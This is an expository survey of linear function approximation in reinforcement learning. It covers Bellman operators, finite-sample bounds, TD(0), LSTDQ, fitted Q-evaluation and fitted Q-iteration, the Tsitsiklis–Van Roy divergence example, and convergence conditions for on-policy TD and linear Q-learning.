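# Linear function approximation in reinforcement learning: feature conditions, capacity measures and finite-sample guarantees

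## Value functions, linear features and finite-sample bounds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent makes sequences of decisions. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. From this experience it must learn which actions bring the most reward over time. To do this, many methods estimate a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state and action onward. A table can hold these estimates when there are few states, but a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs take far too many values for a table, and most states never appear twice in the data. Linear function approximation replaces the table with a weighted sum of chosen features. The algorithm then estimates only the weights, and what it learns in one state carries over to states with similar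 features.

Theorists use finite-sample bounds to study how much data these methods need. A finite-sample bound is an inequality that limits how far the learned behaviour falls short of the best possible, given $n$ data points.

### Markov decision processes and value functions

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write as a tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,R,\gamma,d_0)$. The first state is drawn from $d_0$. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026),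 in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that some policy of this kind, which ignores the past, is always optimal.

The discount factor $\gamma<1$ multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is its expected discounted return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t]$, which never exceeds $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward per step. Rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away contribute little to the value, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is an effective horizon, equal to 100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$. Other papers use no discount and fix the length of every episode at $H$ steps. Their bounds contain powers of $H$ where discounted bounds contain powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

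The Q-function of a policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from that pair. The greedy policy of a function $f(s,a)$ is $\pi_f(s)=\arg\max_a f(s,a)$. The greedy policy of $Q^*$ is optimal from every starting state, so knowing $Q^*$ is enough to act optimally.

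Both Q-functions satisfy an equation that links one step to the next. Define two operators on functions of state and action:

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi)\big],\qquad (\mathcal T f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big],$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',a')$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes. The first is the Bellman operator of the policy $\pi$ and the second is the Bellman optimality operator; the result of applying either to $f$ is a Bellman backup of $f$. $Q^\pi$ is the only function that $\mathcal T^\pi$ leaves unchanged, and $Q^*$ is the only one that $\mathcal T$ leaves unchanged.

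These operators are also contractions. Suppose two functions differ by at most $c$ at every state and action. Averaging over next states and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap beyond $c$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then reduces it to at most $\gamma c$. An agent that knew $P$ and $R$ could therefore use value iteration, which starts from any function and applies $\mathcal T$ repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. At $\gamma=0.99$, 459 rounds are enough to cut the error a hundredfold.

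One can score a policy directly by reweighting logged trajectories, but value functions can make better use of the data. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from a policy that picks each action with equal probability. To score the policy that always picks the first action, the reweighting estimator can use only trajectories that took the first action at every step. With 30 steps, that is about one trajectory in a billion. Yet the problem has only two state-action pairs, and the data contain plenty of both. Value functions can use these data because all the trajectories pass through the same state.

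### Feature maps and the linear class

A feature map $\phi$ turns a state and action into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the linear class is the set of all functions $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ with $\theta$ a vector of $d$ weights. These functions are linear in the weights, but the features can be any function of the state and action.

The simplest choice is one-hot features, with one feature for each state-action pair that equals 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. Then $d=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$, the weight vector is the table itself, and every theorem about linear classes applies to tables as a special case. State aggregation instead sorts the states into groups and assigns one feature to each combination of group and action. For example, a thousand states on a line, split into ten blocks of a hundred, need ten weights per action, and the resulting value function for each action is constant within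 each block.

Tile coding overlaps several such partitions, each slightly offset from the others. With a two-dimensional state and four grids of 4 by 4 tiles, there are 64 features per action, and exactly four of them equal 1 at any point. Nearby points share most of their tiles, so their estimates sum mostly the same weights. The offsets give a finer resolution than any single grid.

The fourth example is the last layer of a neural network. The outputs of the layer before it serve as $\phi$, and the final weights are $\theta$. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, explicitly allow $\phi$ to be hand-crafted or a pre-trained network. The bounds for linear classes treat $\phi$ as fixed before the data arrive, so they do not cover a network that adjusts all its layers on the same data, as deep Q-learning does.

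A small $d$ does not help if the features leave out what the decision depends on. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, discusses balancing a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. The state has four variables, so ten bins for each give a table of 10,000 states. Steier instead proposes five linear features: the four variables and an indicator for pushing right. But with these features, pushing right changes the estimated value by the same amount in every state, so the greedy policy always pushes the same way and the pole falls. This can happen even if the features fit the returns with a modest average error, which they could well do. Using a separate copy of the four variables for each action gives eight features and lets the preferred action depend on the state.

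### Offline, online and simulator access

Bounds also differ in how the learner gets its data. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ that some other policy produced. Most theory assumes that the pairs $(s,a)$ are independent draws from one distribution, which simplifies the analysis because consecutive steps of a real trajectory depend on each other.

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an online setting in which the learner submits a policy in each episode and receives one trajectory, starting from a state that the environment draws. To observe a state far from the start, the learner must find a policy that reaches it.

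A generative model, or simulator, lets the learner choose any state and action and receive a sampled reward and next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kearns and Singh in 1999. This access removes the need to explore, so any remaining difficulty comes from learning. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a weaker variant, the local simulator, which can return only to states the learner has already seen. Bounds for these settings may not be directly comparable because they can count samples in different units. An online "sample" is often a whole episode, which corresponds to $H$ samples from a generative model.

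### What linear regression would give

The benchmark for all of this is ordinary linear regression. Take $n$ independent pairs $(X,Y)$, where $Y$ equals $X^\top\beta^*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and fit the weights by least squares. The expected squared error of the fitted function, averaged over new draws of $X$, is then about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that, whatever the distribution of $X$, no estimator can guarantee an error below $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ over all possible $\beta^*$. The paper also shows that, under regularity conditions on $X$, least squares attains $\sigma^2 d/n$ up to a factor that tends to 1 as $n$ grows relative to $d$. With 20 features, unit noise and 2,000 data points, the error is about 0.01. These bounds do not depend on the number of distinct inputs, which can be infinite.

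The regularity conditions are needed because, if $X$ falls on some hyperplane with positive probability, all $n$ samples may lie there, and the data then give no information about the remaining direction. When the data do cover every direction, regression also bounds the error at each point. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb E[XX^\top]$ be the feature covariance matrix, and let the features have length at most 1. The squared error at any point is at most the average squared error divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. That eigenvalue is at most $1/d$, because the $d$ eigenvalues add up to at most 1. In the best case, when it equals $1/d$, the squared error is at most about $\sigma^2d^2/n$ at every point, including points not in the data.

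If $Q^*$ were linear in $d$ known features and the learner had noisy labels of it, reinforcement learning would be easy. The learner would fit a function $f$ within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ everywhere and act greedily on it. Each greedy action would be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, so the total loss over the effective horizon would be at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The amount of data needed would be polynomial in $d$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and would not depend on the number of states. When an episode lasts a single step, the observed reward is such a label, and Wang and colleagues accordingly treat supervised learning as offline reinforcement learning with $H=1$. Over many steps, a learner with a simulator can still get noisy labels for a fixed policy $\pi$ by running it from $(s,a)$ and adding up the discounted rewards. To get labels of $Q^*$ this way, it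 would have to run the optimal policy, which it is trying to find.

### Where the analogy with regression breaks

The learner has no labels for $Q^*$, so it computes labels from its own estimates. In round $k$ of fitted Q-iteration, the basic method of this kind, it regresses on the labels $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')$, where $f_{k-1}$ is the function from the previous round. The average of these labels at $(s,a)$ is the Bellman backup $(\mathcal T f_{k-1})(s,a)$, which need not be linear in the features even if $Q^*$ is. Theorists commonly assume Bellman completeness, which means that the backup of every function in the class is also in the class. Without this assumption, the method can fail badly. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the fixed-policy version diverges even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-weight linear class that contains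 $Q^\pi$.

The other difficulty is that regression controls the average error over the data, while a policy incurs the error at the pairs it visits. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01, and all of it comes from 1% of the data, where the estimate is off by 1. A policy that stays in that 1% incurs a squared error of 1, a hundred times the average. The greedy policy is especially prone to this because it picks the actions with the highest estimated values, and so favors overestimated ones. Good coverage of the feature directions solves the problem in plain regression but not here. Wang and colleagues prove that even with the best possible covariance matrix, and with $Q^\pi$ linear for every policy $\pi$, evaluating a single policy offline can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

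### The shape that most bounds share

A guarantee has to handle both difficulties, and most guarantees for value-based methods end up with much the same parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; h\,\sqrt{C}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\sqrt{\frac{\text{capacity}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)+h\,\gamma^{K}V_{\max}.$$

The left side is the value that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ loses relative to the optimal one, and $\lesssim$ hides constants and often logarithms. More data cannot remove the approximation error $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, which arises because the class does not contain the functions that the regressions are meant to estimate. The estimation error is the regression rate again. The capacity of a linear class is about $d$, and the square root appears because the bound is on the error rather than its square. The range of the values also multiplies this term, but the formula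 omits it. The coverage factor $C$ measures how much more often a policy visits some state-action pair than the data contain it. Its simplest form is the largest such ratio, called the concentrability coefficient. In the example above $C$ is 100, so its square root turns a typical error of 0.1 into an error of 1. The horizon factor $h$ is a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and reflects how errors accumulate from step to step. The last term is the error from stopping after $K$ rounds.

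For fitted Q-iteration, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) gives a bound with every part explicit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(\sqrt{\beta_\mu}\,(2d_F+\epsilon)+2\gamma^{K/2}\bar C\Big).$$

Here $\beta_\mu$ is the coverage factor, $\bar C$ bounds the range of the functions, and $d_F$ is the inherent Bellman error, which measures approximation error as the largest distance from a backup to the class. To reach estimation error $\epsilon$, the sample size $n$ must grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ times the pseudo-dimension, a measure of capacity that equals $d$ for $d$ independent features.

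The error terms differ between theorems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the classic analysis by Munos and Szepesvári as a bound that multiplies the approximation error by $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ and has an iteration term that decays as $\gamma^K$. In *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026), the iteration term is $(\gamma C_B)^M$ after $M$ rounds, where $C_B$ bounds how much one transition can amplify an error. This term vanishes as $M$ grows only if $\gamma C_B$ is below 1. Once the term is smaller than the statistical errors, further rounds hardly improve the guarantee.

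In a finite-sample guarantee, $\varepsilon$ is the loss of value that the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the largest allowed probability of exceeding that loss. No useful bound covers every dataset, because the data are random and an unlucky draw can mislead any algorithm. "With high probability" therefore means with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee concerns expected return, so a policy that meets it can still do badly in a single run.

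Solving the bound for $n$ gives the sample complexity. Steier writes the general pattern as coverage times capacity times a power of the horizon times $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, and calls this a template for reading results, not a theorem. Steier sets the coverage factor to 1 for online and simulator access, where the learner can create its own coverage. Under this pattern, the required data grows slowly as the failure probability $\delta$ shrinks, since lowering $\delta$ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 raises $\log(1/\delta)$ only from 3 to about 10. It grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, quadrupling each time $\varepsilon$ is halved.

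The horizon factor can increase the required sample size more than either. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, rewards are at most 1, so values can reach 100, and the target gap is 1. The leading factor in the fitted Q-iteration bound above is about two million, so $\epsilon$ must be near $5\times10^{-7}$. This makes $1/\epsilon^2$ about $4\times10^{12}$, before accounting for capacity, coverage and range. Jiang and Xie prove a bound for a different method with a leading factor of $V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which reduces $1/\epsilon^2$ to $10^8$. Their method searches over all candidate policies, which is rarely computationally feasible, and their theorem assumes that Bellman completeness holds exactly for every candidate policy.

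## Fitting a linear value function

Take a policy $\pi$ and suppose the learner wants weights $\theta$ that make $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ close to $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Most of the usual estimators work from the same three averages over the data:

$$\Sigma=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big],\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s',\pi)^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a)\,r\big].$$

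Here $\phi(s',\pi)$ is the average of $\phi(s',a')$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the feature covariance matrix of ordinary regression. The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$, which has no counterpart in regression, relates the features at one step to those at the next. With a finite dataset, the learner replaces the expectations with sample averages.

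### TD(0) and LSTDQ

Temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which Sutton introduced in 1988, processes one transition at a time. It compares the current estimate with an estimate made one step later. The gap between them is the TD error $\delta$, and the weights move in proportion to it:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\,\phi(s',\pi)^\top\theta-\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s,a),$$

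where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $r+\gamma\phi(s',\pi)^\top\theta$ were a fixed label, this would be a gradient step on the squared error. But the label also depends on $\theta$, and the update leaves that dependence out. Each update takes a few multiplications per feature, and the learner can then discard the transition, so TD(0) suits long streams of data and very large $d$. In return, the user has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can ruin the result.

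On average, one update moves $\theta$ by $\alpha(b-A\theta)$, where $A=\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$. TD(0) can therefore settle only where

$$A\theta=b.$$

Least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ) estimates $A$ and $b$ and solves this system directly. At the solution, the TD error is uncorrelated with every feature. LSTDQ needs no step size or repeated passes over the data, but it takes about $nd^2$ operations to build $A$ and $d^3$ to solve the system. That is easy with a thousand features, but with 100,000 features $A$ alone has ten billion entries.

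With unlimited data, LSTDQ also requires only weak conditions on the features. Suppose $Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$ for some $\theta^*$. By the Bellman equation, the average TD error at $\theta^*$ is then zero at every state and action. Multiplying by $\phi(s,a)$ and averaging gives $A\theta^*=b$. If $A$ is invertible, $\theta^*$ is the only solution, so LSTDQ recovers $Q^\pi$ whichever policy collected the data.

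### Fitted Q-evaluation and fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is the fixed-policy version of fitted Q-iteration. Each round fits new weights by least squares to the labels $r+\gamma\phi(s',\pi)^\top\theta_k$. For a linear class, one round is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\Sigma^{-1}\big(b+\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\theta_k\big).$$

If a round of FQE leaves the weights unchanged, then $\Sigma\theta=b+\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\theta$, which is the LSTDQ equation $A\theta=b$. So if FQE converges, it converges to the LSTDQ solution, which LSTDQ computes in one step with linear features. The advantage of FQE is that each round is an ordinary regression, so the learner can replace the linear class with decision trees or a neural network and keep the rest of the procedure.

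Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) estimates $Q^*$ in the same way, with the best next action in the labels:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E\Big[\phi(s,a)\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta_k\big)\Big].$$

The maximum makes this update nonlinear in $\theta_k$, so no single linear system gives the solution. Least-squares policy iteration instead uses LSTDQ to estimate the Q-function of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats on the same data.

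TD(0) and FQE look quite different, but Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write both as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+M\,(b-A\theta_k).$$

In TD(0), averaged over the data, $M=\alpha I$. In FQE, $M=\Sigma^{-1}$. Deep Q-networks fall between the two. They compute the labels with a frozen copy of the weights, called a target network, and take $t$ gradient steps before refreshing it. In the linear case this gives $M=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(I-\alpha\Sigma)^i$, which equals $\alpha I$ when $t=1$ and approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$ as $t$ grows, if $\alpha$ is small enough. The choice of $M$ affects whether the iteration reaches the solution, but does not change the solution itself.

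### Bellman residual minimization

Regression methods usually minimize one loss, which also lets the user compare candidate functions. TD(0) and FQE have no such loss, since their labels keep changing. Bellman residual minimization supplies one by measuring how far a function is from satisfying the Bellman equation:

$$\mathcal E(f)=\mathbb E\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big].$$

This is a sensible target because the residual bounds the error in the values. As Jiang and Xie recall, if $f$ differs from $\mathcal T^\pi f$ by at most $c$ at every state and action, then $f$ differs from $Q^\pi$ by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$.

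The difficulty is estimating the loss. $\mathcal T^\pi f$ is an average over next states, but in a large state space the data usually contain only one next state for each pair $(s,a)$. Using that one sample in place of the average gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2\big]=\mathcal E(f)+\text{the average variance of the label } r+\gamma f(s',\pi).$$

The noise term here depends on $f$, so minimizing the sum favors functions that assign similar values to different next states. In ordinary regression, the similar noise term is the same for every candidate function and does not affect which one minimizes the loss.

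For example, suppose a state leads with equal probability to $u$ or $v$, without reward. The episode then ends with reward 1 from $u$ and 0 from $v$, so their true values are 1 and 0. Suppose also that the learner can assign any value to each state, that $\gamma=0.95$, and that a third of the data comes from each state. Even with infinite data, minimizing the single-sample loss gives about 0.84 for $u$ and 0.16 for $v$, although the rewards there are noiseless.

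In 1995 Baird proposed drawing two independent next states for every pair and multiplying the two resulting errors, which gives an unbiased estimate of $\mathcal E(f)$. This double sampling requires a simulator. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed a correction in 2008 that works on a fixed dataset. It estimates the variance of the label with a second regression and subtracts it:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E\big[(f(s,a)-y_f)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(g(s,a)-y_f)^2\big],\qquad y_f=r+\gamma f(s',\pi).$$

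If $\mathcal G$ contains $\mathcal T^\pi f$, the error of the best $g\in\mathcal G$ is exactly the variance of the label, and subtracting it leaves $\mathcal E(f)$. Otherwise, the correction subtracts too much. The usual choice is $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$, and requiring $\mathcal F$ to contain $\mathcal T^\pi f$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$ is called Bellman completeness.

With linear features and $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$, the corrected loss simplifies to

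$$(A\theta-b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(A\theta-b).$$

This is zero exactly when $A\theta=b$, so the minimizer is the LSTDQ solution, as Jiang and Xie note. The minimax problem therefore needs no special solver. With neural networks there is no such formula, and it is less clear whether a learner can solve the problem efficiently.

### A two-state example

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show divergence with an example that has two states and one action. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Both states lead to the second state and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero and $\theta=0$ represents them exactly. Half the data come from each state.

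The averages are

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12(1^2+2^2)=\tfrac52,\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}=\tfrac12(1\cdot2+2\cdot2)=3,\qquad b=0.$$

One round of FQE therefore multiplies $\theta$ by $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}/\Sigma=6\gamma/5$. When $\gamma=0.95$, the factor is 1.14, so any error in the starting weight grows about 700-fold in 50 rounds.

For LSTDQ, $A=(5-6\gamma)/2$. At $\gamma=0.95$ this is $-0.35$, and solving $-0.35\,\theta=0$ gives the correct answer, zero. TD(0) diverges on the same problem because its average update multiplies $\theta$ by $1+0.35\alpha$, which exceeds 1 for every positive step size. At $\gamma=5/6$, $A$ is zero, so every $\theta$ solves the system and LSTDQ has no unique solution. When $\gamma$ is close to $5/6$, small errors in $b$ cause large errors in $\theta$. At $\gamma=0.83$, for example, $A$ is 0.01, so if noisy rewards put the estimate of $b$ off by 0.01, the estimate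 of $\theta$ would be off by 1.

Minimizing the true Bellman residual works in this example. At $\gamma=5/6$ the residual equals $0.28\,\theta^2$, which has its only minimum at zero. Each state has only one successor, so a single sample is enough to measure it. But the corrected loss with $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$ is zero for every $\theta$ at that discount. The labels are $2\gamma\theta$ at both states, while every function in the class is twice as large at the second state as at the first. The second regression therefore fits the labels badly, and the corrected loss subtracts this error as if it were noise.

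The same calculation gives a test for any linear problem. FQE converges to the same answer from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of

$$\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}},$$

meaning the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. A user can compute this matrix from the dataset before running any rounds. LSTDQ needs less. Wu and colleagues prove that $A$ is invertible exactly when the features are linearly independent and 1 is not an eigenvalue of this matrix. They point out that Ghosh and Bellemare had taken independent features alone to be enough, and the example at $\gamma=5/6$ shows why they are not.

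TD(0) needs every eigenvalue of $A$ to have a positive real part, and its average update then converges for a small enough constant step size. Wu and colleagues show that TD(0) can converge where FQE does not, and that FQE can converge where TD(0) does not. Changing the second feature in the example from 2 to $-2$ and putting 95% of the data at the first state gives a case where only TD(0) converges. At $\gamma=0.95$, FQE multiplies $\theta$ by about $-1.4$ each round, so the weight flips sign and grows. But $A$ is about 2.8, so TD(0) converges for any step size below 0.72. FQE overshoots here because it moves all the way to the best fit for its current labels, while TD(0) takes a small step in the same direction and then recomputes the labels.

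### Why the backup and the regression conflict

Each round of FQE applies the Bellman backup, then projects the result onto the linear class by least squares. The backup contracts in the maximum norm, which is a function's largest absolute value. The projection never increases a function's size in the data-weighted norm, $\|f\|_\mu=\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[f^2]}$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. But the backup can enlarge a function in the data-weighted norm, and the projection can enlarge one in the maximum norm. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.95$, starting from $\theta=1$, one round goes as follows.

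| Function | Value at state 1 | Value at state 2 | Maximum norm | Data-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the backup | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| After the projection | 1.14 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.80 |

The backup reduces the maximum norm from 2 to 1.9, and the projection then raises it to 2.28. The backup raises the data-weighted norm from 1.58 to 1.90, and the projection then reduces it to 1.80. Over the round, both norms grow by 14%. Researchers often call the combination behind this growth the "deadly triad": function approximation, labels computed from the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy.

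One remedy is to use a projection that cannot increase the maximum norm. State aggregation has this property because it replaces the values in each group with their average, which is never larger than the largest value. FQI with aggregated states therefore converges from any data that cover all the groups. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, credits the general principle to Gordon and extends it to infinitely many features. The method uses one map from weights to Q-functions and another from Q-functions back to weights, and neither can increase the maximum norm. The update is then a contraction with a unique fixed point, and Wang proves that the error in estimating this point from a single trajectory shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. How close the fixed point is to $Q^*$ depends on how well the two maps represent $Q^*$. The method does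 not cover arbitrary features with weights of either sign. The other remedy is Bellman completeness, under which the backup is already in the class, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

### Data from the policy being evaluated

The conflict also disappears if the data follow the stationary distribution of $\pi$, which is the long-run frequency with which $\pi$ visits each state and action. Let $P^\pi f$ be the expected value of $f$ at the next pair. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $\|P^\pi f\|_\mu^2$ is at most the average of $f^2$ over next pairs. Under the stationary distribution, next pairs have the same distribution as current ones, which gives

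$$\|P^\pi f\|_\mu\le\|f\|_\mu.$$

*Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) proves this inequality for state values in continuous state spaces as well. The backup multiplies $P^\pi f$ by $\gamma$, so it now contracts in the data-weighted norm. The projection does not increase distances in this norm, so a full round of FQE is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. In the two-state example, the policy eventually stays in the second state forever, so on-policy data have $\Sigma=\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}=4$, and each round multiplies $\theta$ by $\gamma$ instead of $1.2\gamma$.

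TD(0) converges for the same reason. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a short proof that, on-policy,

$$v^\top A v\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,v^\top\Sigma v\qquad\text{for every vector } v.$$

With linearly independent features the right side is positive for every nonzero $v$, so the average update always pulls the weights towards the solution.

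The contraction also limits how bad the fixed point can be when $Q^\pi$ is not in the class. Let $\hat f$ be the fixed point and $\Pi Q^\pi$ the projection of $Q^\pi$ onto the class, which is the best approximation available. The error $\hat f-Q^\pi$ splits into two perpendicular parts, one inside the class and one outside it. Since $\hat f=\Pi\mathcal T^\pi\hat f$ and $\Pi Q^\pi=\Pi\mathcal T^\pi Q^\pi$, the part inside is at most $\gamma\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_\mu$. Pythagoras then gives

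$$\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_\mu^2\le\gamma^2\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_\mu^2+\|\Pi Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_\mu^2,$$

and therefore

$$\|\hat f-Q^\pi\|_\mu\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,\|\Pi Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_\mu.$$

The factor is 3.2 at $\gamma=0.95$ and 7.1 at $\gamma=0.99$. This is much smaller than the powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the FQI bounds, but it applies only to evaluating one policy, with error measured under the distribution that policy induces. Off-policy, the LSTDQ factor depends on the data and can be infinite, as it is at $\gamma=5/6$ in the example.

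### How fast on-policy TD learns

Convergence proofs for on-policy TD date from 1996, and finite-sample rates from 2018. Nearly all of them assume linearly independent features. In practice, features are often dependent, for instance when they come from a neural network or include the same quantity twice. With a duplicated feature, only the sum of its two weights affects the values, so the solutions of $A\theta=b$ form a line. For the on-policy case, Wang and Zhang prove that solutions always exist and all give the same values, and that TD(0) converges to the set of solutions with probability 1.

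Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, add a rate. They leave the algorithm unchanged and let the data come from a single trajectory of a finite Markov chain that is irreducible and aperiodic, meaning that it can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The step size at time $t$ is $\alpha/(t+t_0)^{\xi}$ with $\xi$ between 0.5 and 1. If $d_t$ is the distance from the weights to the nearest solution, then for large enough $\alpha$ and $t_0$,

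$$\mathbb E\big[d_t^2\big]\le C\left(\Big(\frac{t_0}{t}\Big)^{k}d_0^2+\frac{\ln T}{T^{p}}\right),\qquad T=t+t_0.$$

Here $k$ is $\kappa>1$ rounded down to an integer, and $p$ is the smaller of $2\xi-1$ and $k-1$. With $\xi=1$ and $\kappa\ge2$, the squared error falls as $\ln t/t$, which matches the $1/n$ rate of regression up to the logarithmic factor. The theorem does not specify $C$, so it gives the rate at which the error falls but not the number of transitions needed to reach a particular accuracy.

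The condition on $\kappa$ is a practical problem. $\kappa$ equals $\alpha$ times a constant that measures how strongly the average update pulls the weights towards a solution. For independent features, the inequality of Melo and colleagues implies that this constant is at least $2(1-\gamma)\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound guarantees $\kappa\ge2$ only when $\alpha$ is at least 10,000, and $t_0$ must then be large to keep the early steps small. The user also rarely knows $\lambda$ in advance.

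Two papers from 2026 aim to remove this dependence. *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers independent samples and uses universal step sizes, which do not need to be tuned to the problem. *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (2026) handles data from a Markov chain by averaging the weights over time (Polyak–Ruppert averaging). With the same step size, the averaged weights achieve both a fast rate, which falls as $1/n$ but gets worse as $\lambda$ shrinks, and a robust rate, which is slower but does not depend on $\lambda$.

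### Linear Q-learning

Q-learning is the version of TD that estimates $Q^*$ directly. It changes the TD error to

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta-\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$$

and otherwise uses the same update. The labels now follow the greedy policy, while the data come from a behaviour policy that must also explore, so Q-learning is off-policy by design. The greedy policy also changes with $\theta$, so the matrix $A$ changes during learning. A spectral test for one matrix is no longer enough, because a product of different matrices can grow even if each one alone would shrink the error. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth rate over all products of the matrices that can arise, and proves a finite-time error bound when it is below 1.

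For a behaviour policy that never changes, Melo and colleagues give a condition that guarantees convergence. Let $\Sigma^*(\theta)$ be the covariance of the features of the greedy actions under $\theta$, in the states that the behaviour policy visits. The condition is that, for some $\eta>0$ and every $\theta$,

$$\Sigma\succeq 2(1+\eta)\gamma^2\,\Sigma^*(\theta),$$

meaning that the difference between the two sides has no negative eigenvalue. The factor of 2 appears only in a corrected version of the paper, and newer work still cites the weaker original condition. The requirement is severe. If the feature vectors have the same length for every action, it can hold only when $\gamma<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. With a table and two actions it can hold only when $\gamma<1/2$, although tabular Q-learning converges for every $\gamma<1$. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and Melo and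 colleagues themselves expect that it will seldom hold in practice.

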